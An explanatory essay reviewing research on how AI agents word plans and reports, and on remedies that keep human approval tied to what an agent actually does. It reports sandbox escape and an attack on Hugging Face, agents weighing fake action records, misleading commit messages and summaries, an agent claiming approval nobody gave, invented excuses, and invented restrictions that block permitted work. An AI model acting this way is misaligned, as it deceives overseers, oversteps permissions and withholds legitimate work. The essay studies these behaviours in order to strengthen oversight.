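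Suppose a manager rates each plan's severity from 0 to 5 and rejects anything above 3. If her ratings of plainly worded plans would be spread evenly along the scale, she approves 60% of them. Now suppose soft wording makes every plan seem 0.48 points less severe. A plan she would have rated 3.4 now seems like a 2.92, so she approves it. The same happens to every plan between 3 and 3.48.

Those plans take up 0.48 points of a five-point scale, so 9.6% of all plans move from rejection to approval. The manager now approves 69.6% of plans instead of 60%, and she would have rejected about 14% of the plans she approves (9.6 out of 69.6) if they had been described plainly. If the agent sends her 1,000 plans a year, she approves 96 that she would otherwise have rejected.

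A stricter manager is affected more, in proportion, because she approves fewer plans to begin with.

| Highest severity she accepts | Approved in plain words | Approved in soft words | Share of soft-worded approvals she would have rejected in plain words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 29.6% | 32% |
| 2 | 40% | 49.6% | 19% |
| 3 | 60% | 69.6% | 14% |
| 4 | 80% | 89.6% | 11% |

The 0.48 figure comes from story ratings that Gorodnicheva and colleagues collected. Their readers judged other people's acts and had nothing to approve, so the wording might influence a real manager less or more. Part of the 0.48 may also come from missing facts rather than tone.

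The other assumptions matter too. Real plans are unlikely to be spread evenly across the severity scale, because most of what a database agent does is harmless. If plans became steadily rarer as severity rose, reaching none at 5, soft wording would move only about 7% of them from rejection to approval. But the manager would have rejected just 16% if they were described plainly, so she would approve about two-fifths of the plans she would otherwise have rejected. If the agent softened only one plan in ten, chosen at random, all these effects would be about a tenth as large.

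Soft wording won't have exactly the same effect on every plan, but that matters less. If it lowered the scores of half the plans by 0.96 and left the others unchanged, an even spread would still give 9.6%.

The example also assumes a manager who judges plans by severity alone and never asks a question. Even so, the softened wording doesn't get the worst plans past her. A plan she would have rated 4.5 in plain words still comes out at 4.02, and she rejects it. The 96 plans that get through are ones she would have narrowly rejected if they had been described plainly. She would therefore have trouble noticing the problem from any single approval, because each would look like a decision that could reasonably have gone either way.

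## Do AI systems describe their own actions in softened words?

AI systems sometimes describe harmful actions in mild or vague words, but most of the well-documented cases are false statements or omissions rather than euphemisms. A direct test would have agents propose harmful and harmless actions, then compare their descriptions with plain descriptions of the same actions. Researchers have measured related things, such as how vague a model's shopping advice is, and have recorded what agents wrote during particular incidents. Their results make soft wording from agents plausible, but don't show how often, if ever, an agent would soften the plans it sends a manager.

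### How training could produce soft wording

An AI agent is usually a language model, a program that generates text, connected to tools with which it can run commands or change files. Developers often adjust language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which works roughly like this:

1. People rate a model's outputs, or choose the better of two.
2. Developers train a second program, the reward model, to predict these ratings, because asking people about every output would be too slow and expensive.
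3. The language model produces many more outputs, the reward model scores them, and training makes the kinds of output that score well more likely.

Suppose an agent is asked to fix a program that fails a test, and it switches the test off instead. It could report "I adjusted the test suite and all checks now pass" or "I switched off the failing test, and the fault is still there". Both reports are true, but a rater who sees only the report may prefer the first because it sounds like finished work. If so, a reward model trained on such ratings gives similar reports higher scores, and the language model learns to write more of them. This can happen without anyone, including the agent, intending to mislead the rater.

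Even a slight preference among raters for the soft report could become a strong habit in the trained model. In a common idealisation of RLHF, training multiplies the odds of the soft report by the odds that a rater prefers it, raised to a power k, where k represents how hard the training pushes towards high scores. Suppose the model starts by using each report half the time, and raters prefer the soft one 55% of the time. After training, the model uses the soft report 55% of the time if k is 1, 73% if k is 5, and 88% if k is 10. These numbers are invented, and real training is messier.

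The claim that raters prefer reassuring text is the weakest step in this account. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites research in which people approved flawed answers that were assertive, flattering or long. This research supports only part of the account, because an assertive answer may reassure people but a vague one is not assertive.

Raters would also have to miss the softening, or not mind it. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) showed pairs of chatbot responses, one manipulative and one neutral, to 34 people in eleven scenarios. Participants readily objected to an overconfident tone or invasions of privacy, but they often missed or accepted politeness, flattery and wordiness, especially when concentrating on a task. None of these is euphemism, but a mild phrase in an otherwise helpful message probably attracts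 as little attention as a polite one.

The pressure towards soft wording should be weaker if raters can see what the agent did, or if developers tell them to reward agents for admitting problems. It disappears if the reward comes only from an automatic check of the finished work, because the wording of the report then doesn't affect the score.

Another, simpler possible explanation is that language models imitate the soft wording in text that people wrote. Programmers were writing "clean up" for "delete" long before anyone used RLHF. If imitation is the only cause, models should be about as vague before RLHF as after it, but if raters' preferences are responsible, RLHF should make them vaguer.

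### Vague and misleading shopping advice

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after RLHF. The title uses "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech produced without regard for its truth. Two small models, Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, acted as shopping assistants in 1,200 scenarios. Customers could see prices but not product features, so they had to rely on the assistant's description, much as a principal relies on an agent's.

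Another AI model labelled the responses for four kinds of misleading language. The researchers then estimated how each kind affected the quality of the customers' choices. A negative effect in the table means customers chose worse when the assistant used that kind of language.

| Kind of language | Increase after RLHF | Effect on choices before RLHF | Effect on choices after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
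| Weasel words, such as "may help in some cases" | 26.8% | −0.15 | 0.04 |
| Paltering, or misleading with true statements | 57.8% | −0.49 | −0.89 |
| Claims without evidence | 55.6% | −0.58 | −0.53 |
| Flowery language without substance | 39.8% | 0.11 | 0.08 |

Customers' satisfaction also rose, with more than 80% of the trained models' responses receiving the top rating, which the researchers report as a 48% increase. Ratings improved while the descriptions became less informative, as the training account predicts. On two other sets of questions, weasel words increased by only about 10%.

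Weasel words are the closest of the four to euphemism because they leave the reader unsure what the writer is claiming. After RLHF, they did customers no measurable harm. One possible reason is that customers can tell from a phrase like "may help in some cases" that the product may not help. Paltering, which misleads with true statements, became nearly twice as harmful. A manager who learned to distrust vague phrases might therefore still approve a plan that was precise and accurate but left out the main risk.

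The largest change was in plain falsehood, which is neither euphemism nor paltering. When Llama-3-8b had no information about a feature the customer wanted, it claimed the product had it 20.9% of the time before RLHF and 84.5% of the time afterwards. When its information showed that the feature was missing or unsuitable, such claims rose from 11.8% to 67.9%.

Liang and colleagues also checked whether RLHF had confused the models about the facts. For each statement, they measured the probability that a model assigned to its being true, and whether the model asserted it. They then calculated a "Bullshit Index":

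BI = 1 − |r|

Here r is the correlation between the probabilities and the assertions. An index near 1 means that a model's assertions depend little on what it treats as probable. A model that reliably told the truth would score near 0, and so would one that reliably asserted the opposite, because in both cases the assertions depend on what the model treats as true. RLHF raised the index by 0.285. The models still distinguished true statements from false ones fairly well, but what they told customers depended less on that distinction.

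These figures are better for comparing models before and after training than for estimating how often people meet such language. When people labelled the same kinds of responses, they agreed only slightly more often than expected by chance. The AI labeller matched the majority's label in 70% to 90% of cases. The models were small and are now old, and the training rewarded customers' immediate satisfaction, before they could discover that a product lacked what they wanted. Companies that train newer agents may reward different things.

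The researchers also tested larger models but didn't compare them before and after RLHF. Asking these models to reason before answering increased paltering and flowery language, but reduced weasel words in most of them. When the researchers told a model to serve both the user and a company with different interests, all four kinds generally became more common. In Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, weasel words rose by 13.9%. The researchers didn't ask these models to describe their own actions, but an agent that needs a manager's permission to finish its task may face a similar conflict, because the most informative description of a plan isn't always the one most likely to win approval.

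### Winning approval for wrong answers

Wen and colleagues earlier tested whether RLHF makes people approve work they should reject. They distinguished between whether an answer is correct, whether a person in a hurry thinks it is, and whether the reward model gives it a high score. Training directly raises only the score. If hurried people and the reward model have the same weaknesses, more people will approve the answers even though the answers haven't improved.

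In one task, a model answered a question about a long story and argued for its answer, and people had three minutes to judge it. In another, the model wrote a program, and people had ten minutes to judge it. After RLHF, approval rose by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points, depending on the task and the reward, while correctness barely changed. In one version of the story task, people approved 41.0% of wrong answers before RLHF and 65.1% afterwards.

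Users might approve nearly all of an agent's requests simply because nearly all of them are harmless, so the overall approval rate is not enough to tell whether the wording misleads them. It is more informative to measure how often users approve requests that they would refuse if they understood them.

The trained models persuaded people with selected or made-up evidence from the stories, not with euphemisms. They also wrote programs that were harder to read and had fewer of the faults people usually look for. The study is therefore evidence about training models for approval rather than about softened language.

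Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute even that evidence in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, attributing much of the result to serious bugs. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), but the training software cut them off after 482, so the model often lacked the information it needed to answer correctly. The reward model received none of the story, so it could only score how convincing an argument sounded.

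Chandna and colleagues repeated one version of the story task with a newer model and these problems fixed, and correctness rose along with the reward. When they put the cuts back, correctness fell considerably, but it did not fall as rewards rose, as it had in the original study. They did not repeat the other version of the story task or the part with human judges. They thought the bugs were less likely to explain most of the result for programs, and they agree that training on human feedback creates some incentive to mislead people.

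The original researchers replied that hurried people can't check long articles either, and that many companies lack the computing power to train on long texts. This seems a weak defence of the experiment as an example of ordinary RLHF, since they first presented the training as standard practice and didn't mention that the reward model had no story to check.

But a principal who approves a plan after reading only its description is in much the same position as that reward model. If developers trained agents on such approvals without showing the approvers what the agents had done, they would recreate the flaw that Chandna and colleagues found.

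### A malicious change with an innocuous label

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws when the models broke out of their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI, the models ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's data-processing workers and downloaded four private code repositories.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the evaluators at METR, describes an agent that used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository. The agent attached a commit message, the short note programmers write to explain a change to colleagues. METR calls the agent's message "inaccurate and innocuous".

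A commit message serves much the same purpose as a plan description, because a reviewer may rely on it when deciding whether to accept the change. But if this one was inaccurate, then however mild it sounded, it was a false report rather than a euphemism.

METR received an account that understated this episode. The records were far too long for people to read in six days, so METR's investigators had agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, summarise them. The agent that summarised the malicious change "did not clearly spell out" that the change was malicious and deceptive, so METR considered the summary substantially misleading.

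The investigators had a second agent review the case, and its verdict was even milder. It suggested that the first agent might have overstated the problem, because other agents had approved the change and the attacker may have believed that the repository's owner had approved it too. METR did not catch either agent in a clear lie and had no specific evidence that they had played down the deception on purpose.

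Of these cases, this one is most like the softening in company reports, where each summary can make a hazard sound less serious than the last. The investigators partly explain it by saying that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reading about, much as Carol Cohn found herself doing among the nuclear strategists. If so, an agent could describe another's actions in softened words even with nothing to gain. But GPT-5.6 Sol had also powered about 5% of the agents involved in the attack, and METR could not rule out that it was lying.

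Agents could be blunt when they were reasoning or writing to each other. One considered making a "sanitized fake trajectory", meaning a false record of its actions. Another wondered whether it could "strategically manipulate trajectory evidence". "Sanitized" is a soft word, but "fake" and "manipulate" make the agents' intent fairly clear. In the cases METR saw, the agents believed an automatic scoring system would read the records, and they wanted to fool that system rather than a person.

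These examples suggest that agents don't always use euphemisms for misconduct. The agents weren't asking for anyone's permission, so the examples don't show how they would have worded a request to a manager. The innocuous commit message suggests that an agent's wording may change when the reader could object, but that is a single case. The quotations are also a small selection, since OpenAI let METR publish only thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning.

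Companies can also soften their descriptions of the same events. OpenAI's report describes one operation, in which agents used a leaked Hugging Face credential, as "creative use of combinations of publicly available tools in unexpected ways". Elsewhere, the report plainly calls the attack a compromise of Hugging Face's systems. Comparing agents' descriptions with a developer's official account could miss some softening, because the official account may contain euphemisms too.

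### Approvals that nobody gave

Agents have also misdescribed whether they had permission. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (2026) describes an agent that had been recommending a tool to the head of a research team. The team head replied "continué", which in their mix of English and Spanish usually meant "keep talking". The agent wrote "with your approval, I will proceed to install" and began at once, although an oversight agent had told it to stand down.

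The researcher's reply was ambiguous, so the agent may have misread it. But the agent worded its answer as if approval was still to come, and left no time for anyone to say no. Somebody who later skimmed the log might think the researcher had agreed. The paper calls what the agent did a destructive action, which a reader would hardly guess from the word "install".

During the Hugging Face attack, one agent told the others it would take a fairly risky step unless somebody vetoed it. It waited about 40 seconds, got no answer, and took the silence as permission, much as the CIA's head of security had taken a nod from his director.

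An agent's summary of its own work can also mislead the agent that continues from it. Long tasks produce more text than a language model can handle at once, so many agents periodically write a summary, discard most of the earlier record and continue from the summary. Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, tested how accurately such summaries describe what the agent is allowed to do. Chu used artificial tasks, each with a hidden list of permissions to check the summaries against.

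In one task, Ben Mehta approved a change of name and later withdrew his approval. The agent wrote in its summary that he "approved but added a condition". This is wrong, and it is also milder than the record because it makes a refusal sound like a qualified yes. When Chu ran the next stage four times from this summary, the agent changed the name twice. It never did so when Chu replaced the sentence with neutral filler. Four runs are very few, though, and the agent changed the name in all four when Chu altered a different sentence instead.

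False claims of permission were rare in one set of new tasks, where two AI readers confirmed them in 0.1% of summaries from the model Qwen3-8B and 1.3% of those from gpt-oss-20b. The true rates could be higher, since the readers checked only summaries that a simpler program had flagged. When Chu pooled two sets of repeated runs, replacing the false claims with filler cut unauthorised actions from 24 to 7 in 120 runs. A later set showed a smaller drop, from 17 to 11 in 48 runs. Chu had not planned the pooled comparison, and both models are small.

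Chu also cites OpenAI's figures on its own training. OpenAI flagged summaries with instructions for the next stage to hide failures, or to invent missing data without disclosing it, in 2.15% of cases for one model and 0.27% for another. It reported a lower rate in later training, after improving how it graded the models' behaviour. An instruction to hide a failure would produce an omission rather than a euphemism.

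### Excuses that sound routine

In *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?*, Rodríguez, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026) describe a banking agent that invented technical problems. The agent, based on the older model GPT-4o, was supposed to help customers with their bills, but its rules prevented it from opening the billing records. In one test, it told a customer that a transfer between two computer systems was "taking longer than expected due to a timing issue".

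The agent had no information about any such transfer or timing issue. Its instructions described only a customer records screen with a loading symbol. The wording is as soothing as a euphemism, and a customer would probably just wait, but the explanation for the delay would have been just as false in plainer words.

The researchers deliberately made honesty difficult by removing the billing data, forbidding the agent to drop its role as a bank employee, and, in the harshest tests, not letting it retract anything it had already said. Under these conditions, the agent invented problems in six of eight long conversations. It invented none in 360 turns under milder pressure, when it could still refer the customer elsewhere or admit to being an AI.

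Rodríguez and colleagues slightly overstate when they call the fabrication spontaneous, because by the time it appeared, the agent's instructions already allowed "plausible explanations" and hinted at similar strategies. The hints don't fully explain the fabrication, since they were also present in some conversations without it. Still, the experiment shows what one model did when it had almost no honest way to answer, whereas most office agents can report that they don't have access.

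### Agents that are too cautious

In Chu's experiments, agents invented restrictions more often than they invented permissions. The same readers confirmed a false restriction in 1.2% of summaries from Qwen3-8B and 2.4% of those from gpt-oss-20b, and a false permission in 0.1% and 1.3%, respectively. Agents would be unlikely to invent new restrictions if training had made them tend to try to get past every restriction.

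A typical invented restriction was an instruction to the next stage to "request approval to publish the draft on internal-wiki", when the agent was free to publish it there. This request would only waste a little of a manager's time, but many such requests could do harm if they led the manager to approve requests without reading them.

*When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026) reports a larger effect from telling agents to put caution first. In 51 test cases, Gemini 3 Flash wrongly held back from acting 9.8% of the time with ordinary instructions and 86.3% with cautious ones. An agent's tendency to see danger evidently depends heavily on its instructions. But an agent that refuses too often could still use mild words for the actions it does propose.

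The same paper tested how agents react to other people's descriptions of risk. The agents had to decide whether to take an action, such as distributing a document, that conflicted with a litigation hold (a legal duty to preserve evidence). Some read an explicit warning about the risk, and others read a factual description of the same hold. The table shows how often they held back.

| Model | Explicit warning | Factual description |
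|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 95% | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43% | 14% |

There were only seven cases, and the difference is statistically clear only for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The factual description stated the hold and left the agent to work out why it mattered, so it wasn't a euphemism. In at least one case, an agent read the facts and distributed the document anyway.

This result is a reason to be cautious about having one AI system check another's plans. The checker could approve a risky plan even if the description included every fact, because nothing in it was labelled as a risk. The experiments on the word "torture" suggest that people may have the same weakness.

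## Which ways of wording a plan keep approval tied to the act?

The most promising remedy is to make the agent state what will change, for whom, by how much, and whether anyone can undo it. Plain terms, direct questions and written limits also help. All these remedies work better when soft wording hides a fact than when it only changes the tone. Most of the evidence comes from medical consent forms and negotiations, because few researchers seem to have tested them on plans that an agent sends to a principal.

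### Plain terms and concrete effects

The online shop's agent asked to "retire unused records to free storage". The simplest fix is to replace the soft term "retire" with the plain "delete". The manager now knows that the records will be deleted, but the request still lacks the other facts she needs.

An effect statement supplies them by answering the same questions about every plan. In the version below, the 40,000 records and the missing backup come from the original example, and the other details are made up.

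| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What will change? | The agent will permanently delete 40,000 customer records |
| Who will notice? | Customers who last ordered before 2018, because staff won't be able to look up their purchases |
| Can anyone undo it? | No, there is no backup |
| Why do it? | The database has used 95% of its storage |
| What else would work? | Moving the records to cheaper storage for $10 a month |
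| What has the agent not checked? | Whether the accountant uses the records |

The plan now gives the manager a date she can check instead of the word "unused". She can also see the reason for the deletion, and she might well choose the cheaper storage.

Fixed questions help because a blank answer is easier to notice than a fact missing from a paragraph. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a 0-to-10 harm scale, based on similar questions, for its AI coding agent. Overwriting a scratch file scores 0, because the user can undo it and it affects only one workspace. Deleting rows from a live production database that a business depends on scores 7. The shop's deletion would also score about 7, whether the agent called it "deleting" or "retiring".

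The main weakness is that the agent has to know the effects and report them truthfully. If it wrongly believes a backup exists, it will write something false in plain words. The shop should therefore have a person or a separate program check the answer about backups.

The experiments on bribery and fraud showed that giving people the facts does not fully cancel the effect of a soft label. The agent should therefore put "permanently delete" in the plan's title, rather than putting "retire" there and explaining it in the text below.

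### Trials of plainer consent forms

People who join a medical study sign a form describing what will happen to them. In *A randomized control trial of re-designed and shorter research informed consent forms*, Emanuel, Lopez-Rico and colleagues (2026) tested whether plainer forms help. They asked 334 American adults to imagine being patients considering a stroke drug trial, and gave each person one of three forms to read.

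The long form came from a real trial. The medium and short forms had tables, simpler words and shorter sentences. For example, an editor changed "reimbursed" to "getting paid back". Participants then answered 14 questions without looking back at the form.

| | Long form | Medium form | Short form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pages | 21 | 14 | 3 |
| Words | 7,080 | 3,941 | 1,376 |
| Average score | 65.7% | 79.3% | 69.3% |
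| Could name the drug's most common risk | 31.1% | 68.2% | 57.3% |
| Felt well informed | 93.2% | 96.2% | 95.9% |
| Thought the form too long | 39.8% | 12.1% | 16.1% |

People who read the medium form were more than twice as likely as readers of the long form to know the most common risk. But nearly everyone felt well informed, including the many readers of the long form who couldn't name that risk. Asking a manager whether she has understood a plan is therefore a poor check, and it would be better to ask her what she expects to lose.

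The short form was as easy to read as the medium one, but its readers did not score significantly better overall than readers of the long form. Cutting so much text may have reduced understanding about as much as the simpler words improved it.

The researchers changed the vocabulary, layout and length together, so the trial can't isolate the effect of the vocabulary. The long form was also difficult rather than euphemistic, so the result is better evidence about missing facts than about tone.

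Earlier results are mixed. *Protecting Vulnerable Research Subjects in Critical Care Trials* cites a study by Dresden and Levitt in which people remembered more from a shorter, simpler consent form, and one by Young and colleagues in which a form at a sixth-grade reading level improved comprehension. But *A randomized trial comparing concise and standard consent forms*, which describes itself as the largest such study up to then, found no difference in comprehension between the two. Emanuel and colleagues complain that ethics boards and sponsors often limited how far earlier researchers could simplify a form, which may explain part of the disagreement.

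### Word lists

GM's trainers gave engineers a list of severe words to avoid, which pushed reports towards softer language. A list could flag soft words instead, and the shop might reject any plan that contains "retire", "clean up" or "routine" until the agent rewords it. This check would take almost no effort and apply equally to every plan.

But the same phrase can be a euphemism in one sentence and literal in another. *A Report on the Euphemisms Detection Shared Task* (Lee, Feldman and Peng, 2022) gives the example of "between jobs", which is a euphemism when a talent agent is out of work but not when voters must choose between jobs and the environment. Euphemisms also change over time. If the shop bans "retire", its agent may start to "sunset" records. A list would probably also miss broad, neutral words such as "interrogation".

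Required words seem more useful than banned ones, because the shop can tie them to facts. For instance, the shop could require every plan to delete data that has no backup to include the words "permanently delete" and "nobody can undo this". A program can check for both the backup and the words. However, a manager who sees the same warning on every temporary file will soon ignore it, so the rule should apply only to data that somebody might miss.

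### Asking the agent directly

When Adolf Berle questioned the officials who had brought him the plan for the Dominican Republic, he learned that it was an assassination. Minson, VanEpps and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting the truth, the whole truth, and nothing but the truth*, tested which questions best get people to admit something awkward.

In one experiment, 101 people played hiring managers and would earn an extra dollar if a candidate accepted the job. They knew that junior staff had sued the firm over its culture and were still complaining. The candidate, who was working for the researchers, asked about this in one of three ways.

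| What the candidate asked | Acknowledged the complaints |
|---|---|
| What the manager could tell them about the current culture | 12.1% |
| Whether it was right that there had been no major complaints since the lawsuit | 39.4% |
| How many major complaints there had been since the lawsuit | 100% |

The question that presumed a problem worked best, partly because it is hard to say how many complaints there have been without mentioning complaints. The difference was smaller in an online study of 900 people, who answered questions about habits such as taking a sick day when they weren't sick. Nobody admitted the habit when asked a general question, compared with 18.8% when the question presumed they didn't have the habit and 28.0% when it presumed they did.

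A manager should therefore ask "How many of these records will we be unable to restore?" instead of "This won't cause any problems, will it?" But she won't think to ask that unless she already suspects a loss. A fixed set of questions helps here too, because it can include one about restoring data every time.

Direct questions can also provoke lies. Two negotiation studies in *Curtailing Deception* (Schweitzer and Croson, 1999) found that such questions reduced lies of omission but might increase outright false statements. It is easier to prove afterwards that a logged answer was false than that a phrase was misleading, but the proof won't restore the records. All these results come from people, and an AI agent may react differently. It might even invent a problem because the question presumes one.

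### Saying what the approval does not cover

The manager could approve the request and add, "This does not authorise deleting anything that has no backup." Even if she had misread "retire", her approval would not cover deleting the 40,000 records. In Dougherty's terms, she would have stated a deal-breaker that the agent would otherwise have had to guess.

There is little direct evidence that such exclusions work. The closest is in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes an automatic check that decides whether the coding agent may act. In most of the failures Anthropic examined, the check identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated a vague request, such as one to "clean up" a proposed code change, as consent to that action. An explicit exclusion would have made that mistake less likely.

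Exclusions protect only against harms somebody has thought of, and a long list would be tedious to read. The agent must also recognise when it is about to cross a limit. It is safer to enforce the most important exclusions with software, for example by giving the agent no permission to delete data without a backup. Anthropic's coding agent similarly has "hard denies", which are actions the automatic check should never approve, even when a user asks for them.

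### Flagging and rewriting with a second model

A second AI model could check a plan for euphemisms before the manager sees it. Lee and colleagues describe a 2022 competition in which programs had to decide whether a marked phrase was euphemistic or literal, using 1,965 short texts that contained 129 different phrases.

The organisers scored the programs by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two labels. F1 combines how often a program is right when it uses a label with the share of true cases it finds. A perfect program scores 1. The eight ranked programs scored between 0.72 and 0.88, while a program that called every phrase a euphemism would have scored about 0.41. In a separate test on phrases absent from its training data, a program scored 0.74.

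Finding a euphemism that nobody has marked is harder. *Searching for PETs* (Lee, Gavidia and colleagues, 2022) tested a program that picked out the phrases most likely to be euphemisms in 1,382 sentences, each of which contained one. The actual euphemism was among the program's top two choices in 725 sentences (52%).

Newer models may well be better at recognising euphemisms, but research still concentrates on everyday ones. For example, the instructions given to GPT-4o mini in *When Semantic Overlap Is Not Enough* (2026) mention death, illness, firing, bodily functions and sex. A model that recognises "passed away" might still miss that "retire unused records" can mean deleting them.

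False alarms are another problem, because most plans are harmless. Suppose 50 plans in 1,000 contain a misleading euphemism, and a detector catches 90% of them but also flags 10% of the other plans. The manager would receive 45 correct warnings and 95 false alarms.

A model that rewrites plans could introduce its own errors. *CLEAR* (2025) reports that most of the language models asked to improve arguments shortened the text and made its tone more negative. A rewriter could therefore drop a fact or replace a euphemism with an overly harsh term. The closest work on plain restatement concerns medical language. In *Enhancing Accessibility of Medical Texts through Large Language Model-Driven Plain Language Adaptation* (2026), human judges scored rewritten texts for accuracy, completeness, simplicity and brevity. Anyone testing a rewriter for plans should also score these qualities separately,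 since omitting the fact that there is no backup would make a plan both simpler and shorter.

A model can't tell from the description alone what "retire" will do, so it needs to see the command the agent intends to run. Anthropic's automatic check works roughly this way. It sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, which might sway it. In Anthropic's own test, the check blocked 89% of clearly dangerous commands, though the programmer Simon Willison pointed out that the other 11% got through. A model that wrote the effect statement from the command would have the same advantage, but the agent that summarised the Hugging Face attack for METR had the full record and still played the attack down.

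### A two-wording test

With these remedies alone, a principal can't tell whether tone is still influencing her decisions. She could test this by showing different reviewers two descriptions of the same plan, with the same facts but different wording. If reviewers approve one version more often, the wording probably determines the outcome in some cases. This test is a proposal rather than an established practice, but it uses the same design as the experiments on euphemism.

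For the shop, both versions would contain the full effect statement, but one would be titled "Retirement of old customer records" and the other "Permanent deletion of old customer records". Reviewers would decide whether to approve the plan and then describe in their own words what would happen to the records. From their descriptions, the shop could tell whether a title had misled them or only differed from the other in tone.

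A disagreement between two reviewers would be very weak evidence that wording matters. If each approves 60% of plans, independently of the other and of the wording, they will disagree about 48% of the time. In the earlier example, soft wording raised approvals from 60% to 69.6%. It would take about 385 independent decisions on each wording to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size at the usual threshold for statistical significance. A company that supplies the agent to thousands of shops could collect that many, though a single shop would struggle to.

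The rationale for the test comes from the philosopher Eric Chwang (2015), who argues that, at least in medicine, wording is a problem for consent if the person would have refused under a different but equivalent description. He thinks showing the same person both versions doesn't solve this, because a patient who hears "90% survival, 10% mortality" may cling to whichever figure came first. Showing each version to different reviewers avoids that problem, but it reveals only how a group responds, not what this manager would have done under the other wording.

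*Framing Effects Do Not Undermine Consent* argues the opposite, on the grounds that equivalent descriptions contain the same information, so choosing the more attractive one deceives nobody. On this view, a customer who buys a sofa after hearing that 90% of them last over five years has consented, even if "10% don't" would have put him off. If that is right, a gap in approval between two equivalent wordings doesn't show that anyone's consent was invalid.

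The gap would still matter to a shop that relies on approvals to stop bad deletions. The paper's defence of helpful framing in medicine also depends on the doctor acting in good faith for the patient's benefit, and a manager can't assume similar good faith from an agent whose plans she is supposed to check.

The test can't show which wording is better. Chwang doubts that any wording is neutral for everyone and would rather make people less sensitive to wording. He cites a study in which a short questionnaire removed the effect of wording on medical decisions by asking people to list the advantages and disadvantages of their options. The manager could make such a list before approving anything irreversible. *Framing Effects Do Not Undermine Consent* is much more pessimistic about such methods, and they might not work on a busy manager.

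### Harsh words, needless refusals and unread plans

Plain words can be harsh, but they needn't be harsher than the facts. "Wipe out the purchase histories of 40,000 loyal customers" is a dysphemism, and "loyal" poorly describes people who haven't ordered since 2018. A useful check is whether both supporters and opponents of the deletion would accept the description as accurate. They should be able to agree on the number of records and the lack of a backup, even if they disagree about the title.

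Alarming language might make principals refuse harmless plans, but the evidence from research consent is mixed. In the trial by Emanuel and colleagues, plainer forms made no significant difference to people's willingness to join the study. In the online surveys for *Experimenting with modifications to consent forms in comparative effectiveness research*, rewording the section on compensation for injuries had no detectable effect on willingness either. But *The CORBEL matrix on informed consent in clinical studies* summarises a 1998 review which found that people who received more information and time to think tended to consent less often, though some of those who refused may have had good reasons.

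A needless refusal would cost the shop $10 a month until somebody reconsidered, while a mistaken approval would lose the records for good. Refusal can be the worse mistake when delay is dangerous, as when an agent wants to disconnect a server during an attack. A plan description should therefore also state what will happen if the principal says no.

The objection that nobody will read all this is harder to answer. The medium consent form did better than the short one, but its readers knew that the researchers would test them, and timers on each page discouraged skipping ahead. At work, people often don't read even short requests carefully. Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of requests for permission to take a single action. They reject 39% of the longer plans it proposes, though perhaps often because they want a different design rather than because they spotted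 a danger.

Anthropic also hired 1,053 testers and swapped one permission request in each session for a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic published these results to promote its automatic check, and the testers had no data of their own to lose. But the results suggest that people who have already approved fifty requests can approve even an obviously dangerous one.

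Longer descriptions therefore make sense only if there are fewer of them. The shop could let its agent do easily reversible jobs without asking, and require the full effect statement only for jobs like deleting the 40,000 records, with "nobody can undo this" in the first line.
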